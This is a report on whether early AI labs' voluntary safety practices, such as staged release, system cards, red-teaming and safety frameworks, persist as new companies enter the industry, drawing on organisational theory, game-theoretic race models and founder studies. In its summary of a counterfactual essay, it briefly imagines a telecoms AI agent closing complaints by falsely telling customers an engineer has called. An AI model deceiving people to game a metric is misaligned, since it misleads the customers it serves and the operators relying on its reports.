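# Founder Effects and the Persistence of Early Norms in the AI Industry

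## The first AI labs and their early practices

A founder effect is the lasting influence of a small first group on a population that later grows far beyond it. The term comes from genetics, where the biologist Ernst Mayr gave the classic account of the idea in 1942. When a few individuals leave a large population and start a new one, they carry only a small sample of its genes. A variant that was rare in the old population may happen to be common among the settlers, and it can stay common among their descendants even when they number in the tens of thousands. The Old Order Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, descend from about 200 eighteenth-century settlers and have an unusually high rate of Ellis–van Creveld syndrome, a rare form of dwarfism. The syndrome is common there because one of the founding couples carried the gene, not because anything about life in Pennsylvania favours it.

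Some people who write about AI think something similar happened in the AI industry. OpenAI, Google (including its subsidiary DeepMind) and Anthropic led the development of large language models, and by 2023 they had adopted several safety practices that no law required. They released some models in stages, published documents about their models' limits, asked people to attack their systems before release, and wrote rules for what they would do if a model became dangerous. Many more companies now build models that match or come close to the most capable ones. Whether the early practices survive that growth depends partly on who the newcomers are and where they came from.

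### The companies

DeepMind is the oldest of the first labs. Demis Hassabis and two co-founders started it in London in 2010. Hassabis later recalled in a letter to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023) that many people at the time thought of general AI as science fiction. Google bought the company in 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023), and for nine years ran it alongside its American group, Google Brain. The Next Web described an internal rivalry between the two. Google merged them in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Hassabis told staff they now needed to work "with greater speed".

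OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. Openness was at least as prominent in that text as caution. The wording has since changed. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release for the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks from technology. In that copy, OpenAI wanted AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but on OpenAI's website the sentence now ends "as possible". An editor may only have tidied a clumsy phrase, but the difference shows why researchers studying founding norms need copies made at the time.

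Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. They included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, his sister Daniela, who had been its vice president of safety and policy, and at least nine others, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). In its May 2021 announcement, Anthropic (2021) listed the team's earlier research, including GPT-3, scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with size, data and computing power) and a well-known paper on safety problems. The founders therefore brought both OpenAI's method of building larger models and its worries about them.

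The later entrants are the developers that reached or neared the frontier after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Some have close ties to the first labs. Musk started xAI in March 2023, partly out of dislike for OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026), and hired a chief engineer who had worked at DeepMind. Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had developed its Grok models partly by distillation, meaning it trained them on the outputs of OpenAI's models. SpaceX absorbed the company, referred to here as xAI, in February 2026, and Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported its latest change of name, to SpaceXSI. Mistral's three founders, who started the Paris company in 2023, came from DeepMind and Meta.

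The founders of the Chinese entrants have no such ancestry. Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in July 2023 with money from the hedge fund High-Flyer. Alibaba, an e-commerce company, began releasing its Qwen models the same year. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, started in Beijing in 2019, before Anthropic, but counts as a later entrant because its models neared the frontier later. Meta and Microsoft fit neither group neatly, because Meta opened its AI laboratory in 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, and Microsoft owns 23.3% of OpenAI.

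Ilya Sutskever left Google to become OpenAI's first research director, as Popular Science's *New 'OpenAI' Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* reported at the time. He left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Its chief scientist, John Schulman, was on OpenAI's founding team. Labs with these shared origins have different release policies. Thinking Machines lets anyone download its flagship model, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not allow this for their strongest models.

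### The practices and their dates

Staged release means making a model available in steps, by size, user group or type of access, so that the developer can study risks before wide release. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019.

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to state its uses, limits and test results. A system card is longer and covers the deployed product and its safety tests.

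Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a model to find harmful behaviour before others do. The name and the practice come from military planning and computer security.

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding when a model crosses a risk threshold. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Some frameworks contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment if adequate safeguards are not ready. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Anthropic published the first one that September.

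Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Open release limits the safety practices available to a developer. The developer can test the model and delay its release, but after release the developer cannot withdraw it, watch how people use it or add safeguards to copies already in circulation.

| Year | Practices | Companies |
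|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | OpenAI launches as a non-profit |
| 2019 | Google researchers propose model cards; OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages | Z.ai starts |
| 2021 | | Anthropic starts |
| 2022 | DeepMind and Anthropic publish studies of red-teaming language models | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | OpenAI publishes a system card for GPT-4; seven companies make safety pledges at the White House; Anthropic publishes the first safety framework | xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek start; Alibaba releases its first Qwen models; Google merges DeepMind and Brain |
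| 2024 | Sixteen companies promise safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul | Safe Superintelligence starts |
| 2025 | Twelve companies have published frameworks by December | DeepSeek's R1 model draws worldwide attention; Thinking Machines Lab starts |
| 2026 | A California law, SB 53, makes frameworks compulsory for large developers | SpaceX absorbs xAI |

These dates complicate the comparison with genetics, because none of the practices goes back to a lab's first year. OpenAI was three years old when it held back GPT-2, and Anthropic was in its third year when it published a safety framework. By then xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek already existed. The practices date from the early years of the industry, not from the founding of the companies. A founder effect inside a company therefore requires that the founders brought a disposition that later produced the practice, while a founder effect across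 the industry requires only that the first companies set an example and others copied it.

### The hypothesis

In July 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, remarked that the debates about AI safety would be different had the advances come from IBM. If the same technology from a different inventor would have led to a different debate, then some of what now looks like a response to the technology was inherited from the people who developed it first.

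The founder-effect hypothesis may be right about some early practices and wrong about others, so each practice needs to be tested separately. IBM's researchers proposed "FactSheets" for AI services in 2018, and these closely resemble model cards. An industry led by IBM would probably have had documentation too. IBM seems much less likely to have promised to stop training a model because it might become too dangerous.

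*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, gives a longer version of the thought experiment. It describes a world without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, in which nobody prominent ever worried about advanced AI. Cloud companies release language models as dull infrastructure and leave guardrails to their customers. When an automated agent at a telecoms company learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already called, the industry improves its monitoring, and nobody suggests a pause. Regulators eventually demand human review in particular settings. Progress starts later, then speeds up, and attention to catastrophic risk arrives when it is probably too late.

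The essay's own verdict is that "none of this is evidence", which is fair, but it usefully distinguishes the precautions that commercial pressure produces from those it does not. Even in the imagined world, companies end up with logs, rate limits and human checks because failures cost them money, but they do not prepare for harms that have not happened yet. People who hold this view add that real firms that began with safety in mind behave very differently from those that did not. Their opponents think engineers would have noticed the dangers anyway once the models became capable enough. Much of the disagreement is about whether concern about severe risk arises from working with powerful models or whether someone has to bring it to the work beforehand.

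Critics of the AI safety movement also believe that its founders' influence has persisted, but they regard this as a problem. Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (2023) describes how researchers at Princeton began in spring 2022 to trace the intellectual origins of AI safety and how its ideas were influencing where people, money and research went. The title suggests a worry that one small school of thought has crowded out others. In an interview with Mills, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026), Mollick made the related complaint that talk of doom distracts from risks that are already here. Critics and admirers could therefore agree on how far the founders' influence reaches, because the hypothesis does not depend on whether that influence was good.

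### What counts as lasting

A practice persists if its substance continues, hardens if it becomes stricter or compulsory, and decays if companies drop it, dilute it or keep it in name only. A safety framework, for example, has a form, which is the document on a company's website, and a substance, which is what the company commits to do and then does. Organisations can keep the form and drop the substance, which sociologists call decoupling.

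The twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 differ in substance. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These are real harms, but METR devised such frameworks for catastrophic ones. xAI's framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Counting published frameworks gives all of these the same weight as Anthropic's.

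The companies' safety practices are harder to see from outside than their public statements, and the available measures are rough. In the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated the number of people in safety roles at the leading companies and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. The estimate is a useful check on what the companies say about themselves, but it depends on which jobs count as safety and does not show whether a small team can stop a launch.

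Persistence, hardening and decay can each show up at three levels:

- **The same company over time.** Does OpenAI still do in 2026 what it did in 2019?
- **Spread to new companies.** Does xAI or DeepSeek take up what the first labs began?
- **Adoption into law.** Does a legislature make the practice compulsory?

A practice can weaken at one level while hardening at another, as it would if a lab weakened its own framework in the same year that a state required every large developer to have one. SB 53 partly hardens the practice by requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Developers still choose their own thresholds, so the law requires them to have a framework but holds them only to the commitments they make in it.

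Law also changes what the other two levels can reveal. Once a company must publish a framework, publishing one is no longer strong evidence about its culture. The law is not independent of the first labs, either. In 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation, and eight days later Anthropic published its own, which would have the government test advanced models much as the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's plan closely and found it far more detailed on preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal ones, than on how risk would be measured or who would assess it. A founder effect could thus reach later companies through a statute that the founders helped to shape, and so could the founders' commercial interests.

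### Why early is hard to separate from rich

If the first labs turn out to keep their safety practices better than later entrants, the founders' influence could explain the difference, but so could at least three other factors.

Money is the most obvious explanation. Testing a model for weeks with outside experts is expensive, and so are the staff who write a long system card. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees and DeepSeek about 400, so a shorter document from DeepSeek might reflect only its smaller resources.

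Distance from the frontier also matters. A lab with the world's most capable model does not know what that model can do until the lab has tested it. A company some months behind can reason that its model adds little danger beyond that of models already on the market. Two firms with the same values could make different decisions for this reason alone, and either might change its practice if their positions were reversed.

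Labs' practices also differ by country. Apart from DeepMind, which began in Britain, the first labs are American, and they developed their habits under scrutiny from American politicians, journalists and customers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai answer to a government with its own demands, including censorship, so not every difference between a Californian and a Chinese company is a difference between founders and latecomers. Several later entrants also compete by giving away open-weight models, so what looks like indifference to staged release may be a way to win customers against richer rivals.

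The first labs are also closely connected. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and OpenAI hired its first research director from Google, so a habit common to all three may come from one decision rather than three independent ones.

Some comparisons can still separate the causes. Meta and Microsoft are rich and American but do not descend from the first labs, so wealth and country cannot explain any gap between them and Anthropic. xAI was a well-funded American company whose founders had direct ties to OpenAI and DeepMind, but by the end of March 2026 all of them except Musk had left. Following one company through time removes differences of country and ancestry, but other conditions can change. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* points out that Anthropic said repeatedly at its founding that it did not want to feed an arms race, and later had what many people considered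 the strongest public model. Anthropic's wealth and its place in the race have changed since 2021, so any loosening of its rules could come from either of those as easily as from a weakening of its founders' beliefs.

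## Theories of why early practices last or fade

Sociologists have argued since the 1960s about why organisations keep their early habits, and game theorists have a separate account of when a rule that disadvantages those who follow it survives competition. These theories weren't developed with AI labs in mind, but they make different predictions about what happens to a voluntary safety practice when new companies arrive. Some of the predictions conflict enough that we could test them against each other.

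### Imprinting and path dependence

Organisational researchers use the term imprinting for the process by which an organisation takes on features of its surroundings in a short formative period and keeps them after the surroundings change. They borrowed the term from the study of animal behaviour, where it describes how a newly hatched gosling follows the first moving thing it sees and goes on following it. Their starting point is a 1965 essay by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), a reprint of the essay, opens with the claim that types of organisation have a history that determines part of their present structure.

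Founders have to build with the technology, investors and ideas of a proper company that their period offers. Stinchcombe gave three reasons why an organisation's original form might outlive that period. The form may still be the most efficient one. Tradition, vested interests and a supporting ideology may protect it. Or the organisation may face so little competition that an outdated form does it no harm. Survival through efficiency is not really a founder effect, because a practice that works well would have survived whoever began it. Weak competition hardly describes frontier AI. The case for imprinting in the first labs therefore rests mostly on tradition, interests and ideology.

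In 2013 Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting in three parts. An organisation goes through a brief sensitive period in which it is unusually open to influence, it develops features during that period that reflect its surroundings, and those features persist even though the surroundings change a great deal. Persistence is the hardest part to show, because a lab must keep a practice through a change that would lead a newcomer to skip it, not only through quiet years. The commercial race that followed ChatGPT is the obvious candidate for such a change.

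Later entrants should also carry an imprint, but a different one. OpenAI began with patrons and no product, whereas xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek started when investors and customers wanted competitive models quickly. If imprinting is strong, the later companies should treat safety procedures differently from the first labs even after becoming rich and reaching the frontier.

Marquis and Tilcsik allow for more than one sensitive period, for example during a major organisational transition. This helps the theory account for AI practices that began after a company's founding period. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because anyone can look back at when a lasting habit began and call that a sensitive period. A fair test has to identify the period on other grounds, such as a change of ownership or a first commercial product.

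Path dependence also makes early events matter, but through increasing returns, meaning that each use of a practice makes switching harder. The economist Paul David's 1985 example was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because machines had it, and manufacturers kept building it because typists knew it. Such a practice can start by accident and doesn't need a period of special openness. A lab that has published several system cards has templates, testing software and trained staff, and journalists notice when a card is missing. Path dependence predicts that the practice will last as long as those supports do. If the testing team left and customers stopped asking for cards, a practice sustained only by path dependence should stop, whereas an imprinted lab should hire a new team.

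### How companies grow alike

Neither theory explains how a practice spreads between companies. For that, most researchers turn to *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), a reprint of a 1983 article. It describes coercive, mimetic and normative processes that make organisations in the same field more similar, even as the people running them try to change them.

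*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) defines three pressures that make organisations more alike. Coercion comes from a government or another party powerful enough to punish refusal, such as a large buyer that requires its suppliers to hold a certificate. Imitation comes from uncertainty, when managers cannot tell what works and copy organisations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes mostly from professions, whose members learn the same ideas of proper conduct and carry them from employer to employer.

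One organisation can face all of these at once. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, describes the New York public television station WNET, which DiMaggio and Powell observed while the Reagan administration was cutting its funding. The station depended on government money, so it was under pressure not to offend critics in Washington. Consultants who were promoting the same few models everywhere advised it to replace its autonomous departments with a top-down structure, and it ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

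The coercion theory predicts that AI safety practices will change soon after a legislature or a big customer makes a demand, at old and new companies alike. The imitation theory predicts that entrants will copy the most admired labs or the labs their staff came from. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a study of a bank that copied practices both from prestigious firms and from firms whose executives it had hired. Under the imitation theory, xAI has a reason to resemble DeepMind that DeepSeek lacks, because xAI's chief engineer came from DeepMind. The shared-training theory predicts that labs recruiting from the same profession will have similar practices, most likely in red-teaming, which has roots in computer security.

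This theory is hard to apply to a race because it assumes that competition is not already making organisations alike. *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture by Powell (2023), explains that where rivalry is fierce and the market selects on performance, organisations grow alike for that reason alone. Elsewhere, organisations in a well-structured field may grow alike if they share regulators, cannot tell what success is, or employ an organised profession. Frontier AI looks like a fiercely competitive market, but mainly in what customers can measure. They can see whether a model writes good code, but hardly anyone can see whether a safety framework would prevent a disaster, so imitation is more plausible for safety practices than for the models themselves.

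The evidence for the general theory is also weaker than its fame suggests. Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude that after three decades of research it is hard to say how well supported the theory is, partly because scholars never agreed on what is supposed to become similar. One study of British public organisations found a great deal of conformity when it measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less when it measured convergence on a common practice. The twelve safety frameworks that METR compared would probably also show more compliance than convergence.

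### Form without substance

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained how organisations can look alike on paper but work differently. Organisations need to appear legitimate as well as to work efficiently, so they adopt the departments, policies and procedures that society regards as proper. Applying those rules literally would often get in the way of the work, so organisations usually decouple their daily activity from the formal rules. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is the No Smoking sign, which protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it.

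They also expected such organisations to keep inspection and evaluation to a minimum and to set vague goals. Hospitals, for example, undertake to treat patients, not to cure them. A safety framework that commits a company to "assess" a risk, without stating what result would stop a release, is similarly vague. Decoupling therefore predicts that companies will readily publish documents but resist outside checks. Comparing successive versions of the same pledge can show whether its wording has become vaguer, but not what staff do.

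The room for this depends on how easily outsiders can judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrasted cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with high school graduates, who are harder to discredit through legal action. Similarly, outsiders can judge a model's abilities more easily than its safety against rare, severe harms.

Decoupling is not simply lying, however, because a vague policy may accompany careful work. Meyer and Rowan thought that displays of good faith could commit people to making things work behind the scenes. Practice may also catch up with policy. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite Lauren Edelman's research on employment equity laws, under which American organisations changed their formal structure first and their practice later, despite having considerable influence over what counted as compliance. A compulsory safety framework might develop in the same way,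 though it would matter who wrote the rules. Meyer and Rowan observed that powerful organisations try to build their own procedures into law and public opinion, as car manufacturers did when they sought to shape the legal standards for a satisfactory car.

### How practices dissolve

Powell conceded in his lecture that a theory of how practices take hold needs an equivalent theory of how they are lost. Christine Oliver had offered one in 1992. Patora-Wysocka (2015), in *Deinstitutionalization of Practice*, summarises the three kinds of pressure that Oliver identified:

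- **Political:** power shifts inside the organisation, or its leaders come to see the practice as a threat.
- **Functional:** the practice costs too much or no longer does anything useful.
- **Social:** a merger, a new law or a change in public expectations removes the agreement that supported it.

A general tendency to wear out speeds up the loss, and inertia slows it down.

Any of the pressures in Oliver's theory could affect an AI lab. Investors may gain influence as safety staff leave, testing may delay a profitable launch, or a government may lose interest in AI safety. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes an example of the last, an American executive order that revoked earlier orders setting federal AI safety requirements. Oliver's theory predicts that a practice will decay after events like these, and so predicts roughly when, whereas imprinting theory predicts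 that the practice will outlast them.

In *Deinstitutionalization revisited*, Aksom (2021) disputes that established practices dissolve and argues that Oliver's theory confuses popular practices with institutions. In Aksom's view, companies adopt and drop popular practices all the time, but they cannot decide to abandon a practice that people take completely for granted, because people no longer see it as something to evaluate. The distinction is useful but risks being circular, since Aksom can say of any abandoned practice that it was never a real institution. Both theories imply that AI companies can still drop their safety frameworks, which are recent and whose worth is openly disputed inside and outside the labs.

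### Conventions and costly restraints

These sociological theories mostly leave out incentives. Some practices benefit a company only if its rivals follow them too, while others burden the company whatever its rivals do. This difference matters a good deal when new companies enter the industry.

For example, if two companies report test results in the same format, customers can compare their models and both companies gain. A company that uses the format alone does extra work without benefit. The numbers in this table are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

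| Convention | B follows | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **A does not** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company does best by doing what the other does. But if the practice is a month's delay for safety testing, a company that skips it while its rival waits reaches customers first, so its payoff for not following rises from 1 to 4.

| Costly restraint | B keeps it | B abandons it |
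|---|---|---|
| **A keeps it** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A abandons it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here a company does better by abandoning the practice, whether its rival keeps it (4 against 3) or abandons it (1 against 0). Both companies would still prefer both keeping it to both abandoning it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) defines a prisoner's dilemma by these two inequalities.

Suppose that a company meets a rival at random and that a share *q* of rivals follow the practice. Following the convention earns 3*q* on average and ignoring it earns 1, so following is better when more than a third of rivals do. Keeping the costly restraint also earns 3*q*, but abandoning it earns 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 3*q* + 1, which is always 1 more. A convention can therefore survive many newcomers who ignore it, then collapse once fewer than a third of companies follow it. With a costly restraint, companies have a reason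 to abandon it from the start, even if everyone follows it.

Papers disagree about which table fits AI safety. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on strategic scenarios, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, which has the structure of the first table. On that view, a practice is fairly secure as long as companies trust each other to keep it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* is closer to the second table. It describes safety spending as a cost that rivals can undercut, and argues that when one lab weakens its standards, the market rewards others for following.

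Whether a norm of restraint lasts can depend on how dangerous it is to break. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) considers two players who can each press a button that sets off recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Its results follow if pressing is worth 1 to whoever presses and each press lowers both players' payoffs by a risk, *r*. At *r* = 1/4, both are better off if both press. At 3/4 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at 3/2 pressing harms even the player who does it. If a second press adds no further risk, though, *r* = 3/2 produces a stag hunt. Neither player wants to press first, but once one has, the other gains by pressing too. An industry in that position could hold back for years and then abandon restraint all at once because a single newcomer pressed.

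A company that thinks the risk of disaster is small may not see any dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option earn 2 each per round, while two who both choose the safe option earn 1 each. Over a whole race, two players who always play safe expect 59 each, while two who never do expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Never playing safe is therefore worse for the pair only when the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%. Two labs with the same payoffs but different estimates of the danger could reasonably disagree about whether a safety rule serves their common interest.

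Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, and fear of how a rival will react can sustain restraint, though it may not be enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models profit-seeking firms in a setting where danger grows as the leading firm's capabilities move further past a safety threshold. When danger rises in proportion to that gap, racing remains an equilibrium even if the threshold advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

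A penalty for abandoning a practice changes companies' incentives more directly. In the second payoff table, a fine greater than 1 makes keeping the practice the better choice whatever the rival does. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a short race for dominance and finds good outcomes when companies freely choose whether to pledge and then face sanctions, from peers or an institution, if they break the pledge. The first labs' promises had no such sanctions behind them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that companies revise these promises unilaterally and are not accountable to any outside body. Penalties for broken pledges also don't apply to a new entrant that never made a pledge.

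### An illustration of entry

The entry of new companies can affect how common a practice remains, even if no company acts strategically. The following example is this report's own, not a model from the literature. Three companies all follow a practice, two more enter each year, and nobody quits. If half of the entrants adopt the practice, six of the nine companies follow it after three years, and the share tends towards one half. If each entrant instead copies an existing company at random, the share stays at 100%, because every company it could copy follows the practice.

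In the last version, some followers also drop the practice. Entrants copy the companies as they stood at the start of the year, and 10% of the existing followers quit the practice during the year. On average, 2.7 of the original three companies still follow it and both entrants adopt it, so 4.7 of the five companies, or 94%, follow the practice after one year.

| Years | Companies | Half of entrants adopt, nobody quits | Entrants copy, nobody quits | Entrants copy, 10% of followers quit each year |
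|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 100% | 94% |
| 3 | 9 | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 23 | 57% | 100% | 42% |

If the founders all keep their practice but only half of the entrants adopt it, it ends up covering little more than half of the industry. If entrants instead copy existing firms, and some firms abandon the practice, nearly every newcomer adopts it at first. But newcomers also copy the firms that quit, and from the seventh year the share of firms following the practice is lower than in the first case. Early adoption figures could therefore look reassuring even in an industry where the practice is disappearing.

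The example counts a company with a billion users the same as one with a few thousand, so the share of companies following a practice can fall while most users remain covered. Real entrants do not copy at random, and if they copy the leader, one decision by the leader outweighs everything else. The example also assumes that companies that quit never return, that none go out of business, and that each quits independently, although the prisoner's dilemma gives reason to expect one departure to encourage the next. Finally, it treats a practice as either present or absent, so it cannot show dilution or decoupling.

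### Predictions

| Theory | What should happen to a voluntary safety practice | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imprinting | First labs keep it as competition grows; entrants from the race years differ even when rich | First labs drop it as readily as entrants do |
| Path dependence | It lasts while staff, tools and customers' expectations make stopping costly | A lab rebuilds it after losing those supports |
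| Coercion | It hardens at old and new companies soon after a law or a major buyer demands it | Behaviour does not change after the demand |
| Imitation and shared training | Entrants copy admired labs, or labs and professions from which they hire | Adoption has no relation to prestige or hiring |
| Decoupling | Documents spread while their commitments grow vague and companies resist inspection | Companies invite outside checks and act on the results |
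| Dissolving pressures | It decays after changes in power, cost or public expectations | It survives such changes intact |
| Convention | It holds while enough rivals follow, then may collapse suddenly | It erodes steadily while most rivals still follow |
| Costly restraint | It decays without penalties, even when most rivals keep it | Companies keep it at a real cost while rivals do not |

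## Studies of companies and their founders

To test imprinting, researchers need to know what a company's founders intended, what the company did years later, and whether the founders' intentions caused it. Most studies of companies start too late, after accounts of the founders' intentions have become unreliable and the firms that failed have disappeared. Two groups of researchers have come closer than most. One interviewed the founders of young Silicon Valley companies, and the other traced what happened to American start-ups after one of their first members died.

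### The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies

In 1994 a group at Stanford's business school listed 676 technology companies in Silicon Valley that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees. The group approached 250 of these, and 100 agreed to take part (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996, *The Road Taken*). The companies made computers, software, telecommunications equipment, semiconductors and medical technology. The researchers left out subsidiaries and foreign-owned firms, whose habits might come from a parent company. Later recruitment brought the total to more than 170.

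At each company they interviewed a founder, the current chief executive and the manager responsible for staff. They asked founders whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind". About two-thirds could describe one, and almost half had a very clear one. Others thought the question misguided, including one who said that models make start-ups fail and that a company should succeed before finding its model.

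The researchers sorted the founders' answers by why staff would stay, how the company would choose them, and who or what would keep their work on course. Dozens of combinations were possible, but many founders gave one of a few. The 1996 paper named four types, and later papers replaced one of them, the "factory", with bureaucracy and autocracy. The last two columns come from *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) and cover 156 companies.

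| Blueprint | Why staff stay | How the company chooses them | What controls the work | Founders | Chief executives when interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 | 7 |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture | 49 | 37 |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Fit with the company's values | Peers and culture | 11 | 10 |
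| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 8 | 26 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | The boss's oversight | 5 | 5 |
| No clear type | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | 70 | 71 |

The types partly reflect the researchers' own choices. They devised the types after reading the interviews, and when a founder would not rank one answer above another, they assigned a default. The defaults together make up the engineering blueprint, so vague answers may partly explain why it was the most common type.

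### How well blueprints predicted later practice

Baron and colleagues then looked at when each company had adopted 25 personnel policies and documents, among them job descriptions, training, stock options and profit sharing. For 18 of the 25, the speed of adoption differed significantly with the founder's blueprint, after they allowed for the company's industry, age and number of employees. Companies with commitment founders began background checks on recruits at about six times the rate of those with factory founders. Companies with star founders introduced stock options at about three times the factory rate, which makes sense for firms that depend on a few scientists who could leave.

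Much of that pattern is a contrast between factory founders, who wanted and adopted few personnel policies, and everyone else. The evidence that each of the other blueprints led to its own set of policies is weaker. Bigger companies adopted 18 of the 25 policies sooner, while age by itself mattered for only seven. So a company's growth did as much to bring in formal policies as its founder's ideas did, but the founder's ideas still made a difference between companies of equal size. Separating an early AI lab's habits from the effects of its wealth requires the same kind of comparison.

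The paper's other main result is that companies with star, engineering or commitment founders hired a full-time personnel manager at eight or more times the rate of companies with factory founders. Baron and colleagues call this a strong independent effect, but when they also accounted for the founder's business strategy, such as competing on new technology or on low cost, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Founders who plan to win a technology race tend to want a particular kind of workforce, so the data can't fully separate the effect of their strategy from the effect of their employment philosophy. It is similarly hard to attribute an AI lab's caution to its founders' beliefs if caution was also part of how the lab meant to attract researchers and customers.

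A later study, *Building the iron cage* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 1999), examined how founding conditions shape the growth of management and administration in the same group of companies. The founder's original blueprint strongly predicted how heavily managed a company was by the time of the interviews, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not predict it at all. This is probably the project's best evidence of imprinting, because the current chief executive's blueprint should matter more if companies simply do what their leaders want.

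Founders may remember their intentions in a way that fits how things turned out. If they had done so here, the chief executives' descriptions of the present should have given more accurate predictions than the founders' accounts, but they did not. The risk is also lower because, in 82% of the first 100 companies, different people described the founding and dated the personnel policies.

### What happened when the blueprint changed

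If a blueprint is part of a company's foundations, replacing it should harm the company. The researchers looked for that harm in staff departures, company failures and share prices.

In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) counted how many of the chief executive's answers to the three questions differed from the founder's. Annual staff turnover, the share of employees who leave in a year, averaged 13% across 101 companies between 1991 and 1995, and it was higher the more the blueprint had changed. They put the gap between a company that had changed no answers and one that had changed all three at 3.9 percentage points, but this looks like a conversion error. Their equation predicts the square root of turnover, which is 2.594 with no changes and 4.574 with three. Squaring those gives turnover of about 7% and 21%, a gap of about 14 points.

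Long-serving staff seem to have left in the greatest numbers. For each changed answer, the share of employees with at least five years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5 points higher, after the researchers controlled for overall turnover. Replacing the chief executive was also associated with higher turnover, but most of that effect disappeared after they accounted for the blueprint. Staff apparently objected to a new chief executive mainly when that person changed the terms on which they had joined. Among the 54 companies with full data, higher turnover was in turn associated with slower revenue growth.

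Moves towards bureaucracy or autocracy tended to drive people away, but one company that switched from a bureaucratic model to an engineering one had unusually low turnover afterwards. A single company is weak evidence, but people do respond to what the new rules are as well as to the fact that the rules have changed.

The researchers did not know when each blueprint had changed, so high turnover might have prompted the change instead of following it. They found no interviewee who described that sequence, though several described changes of culture as divisive. Hannan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring the change first and then following the companies until June 2001. Of 154 companies, 28 failed, meaning that they closed, vanished or sold themselves on terms that observers regarded as a rescue. Changing the blueprint roughly tripled the rate of failure. Bringing in an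 outsider as chief executive, without changing the blueprint, made no measurable difference.

Hannan and colleagues also expected companies that changed their blueprint to be slower to go public, but found no such effect. Among the 42 companies that went public after the interviews, however, market value grew more slowly at those that had changed their blueprint, by about 5% a month, or 3% if they had also hired an outside chief executive. Hannan and colleagues compound the 5% over three years and get a value 5.8 times higher for a company that kept its blueprint. This assumes that each month's gap carries over in full to the next. Their own estimate of the carry-over is 0.98, which lowers the ratio to about 3.6. That is still a very large difference to infer from 42 companies.

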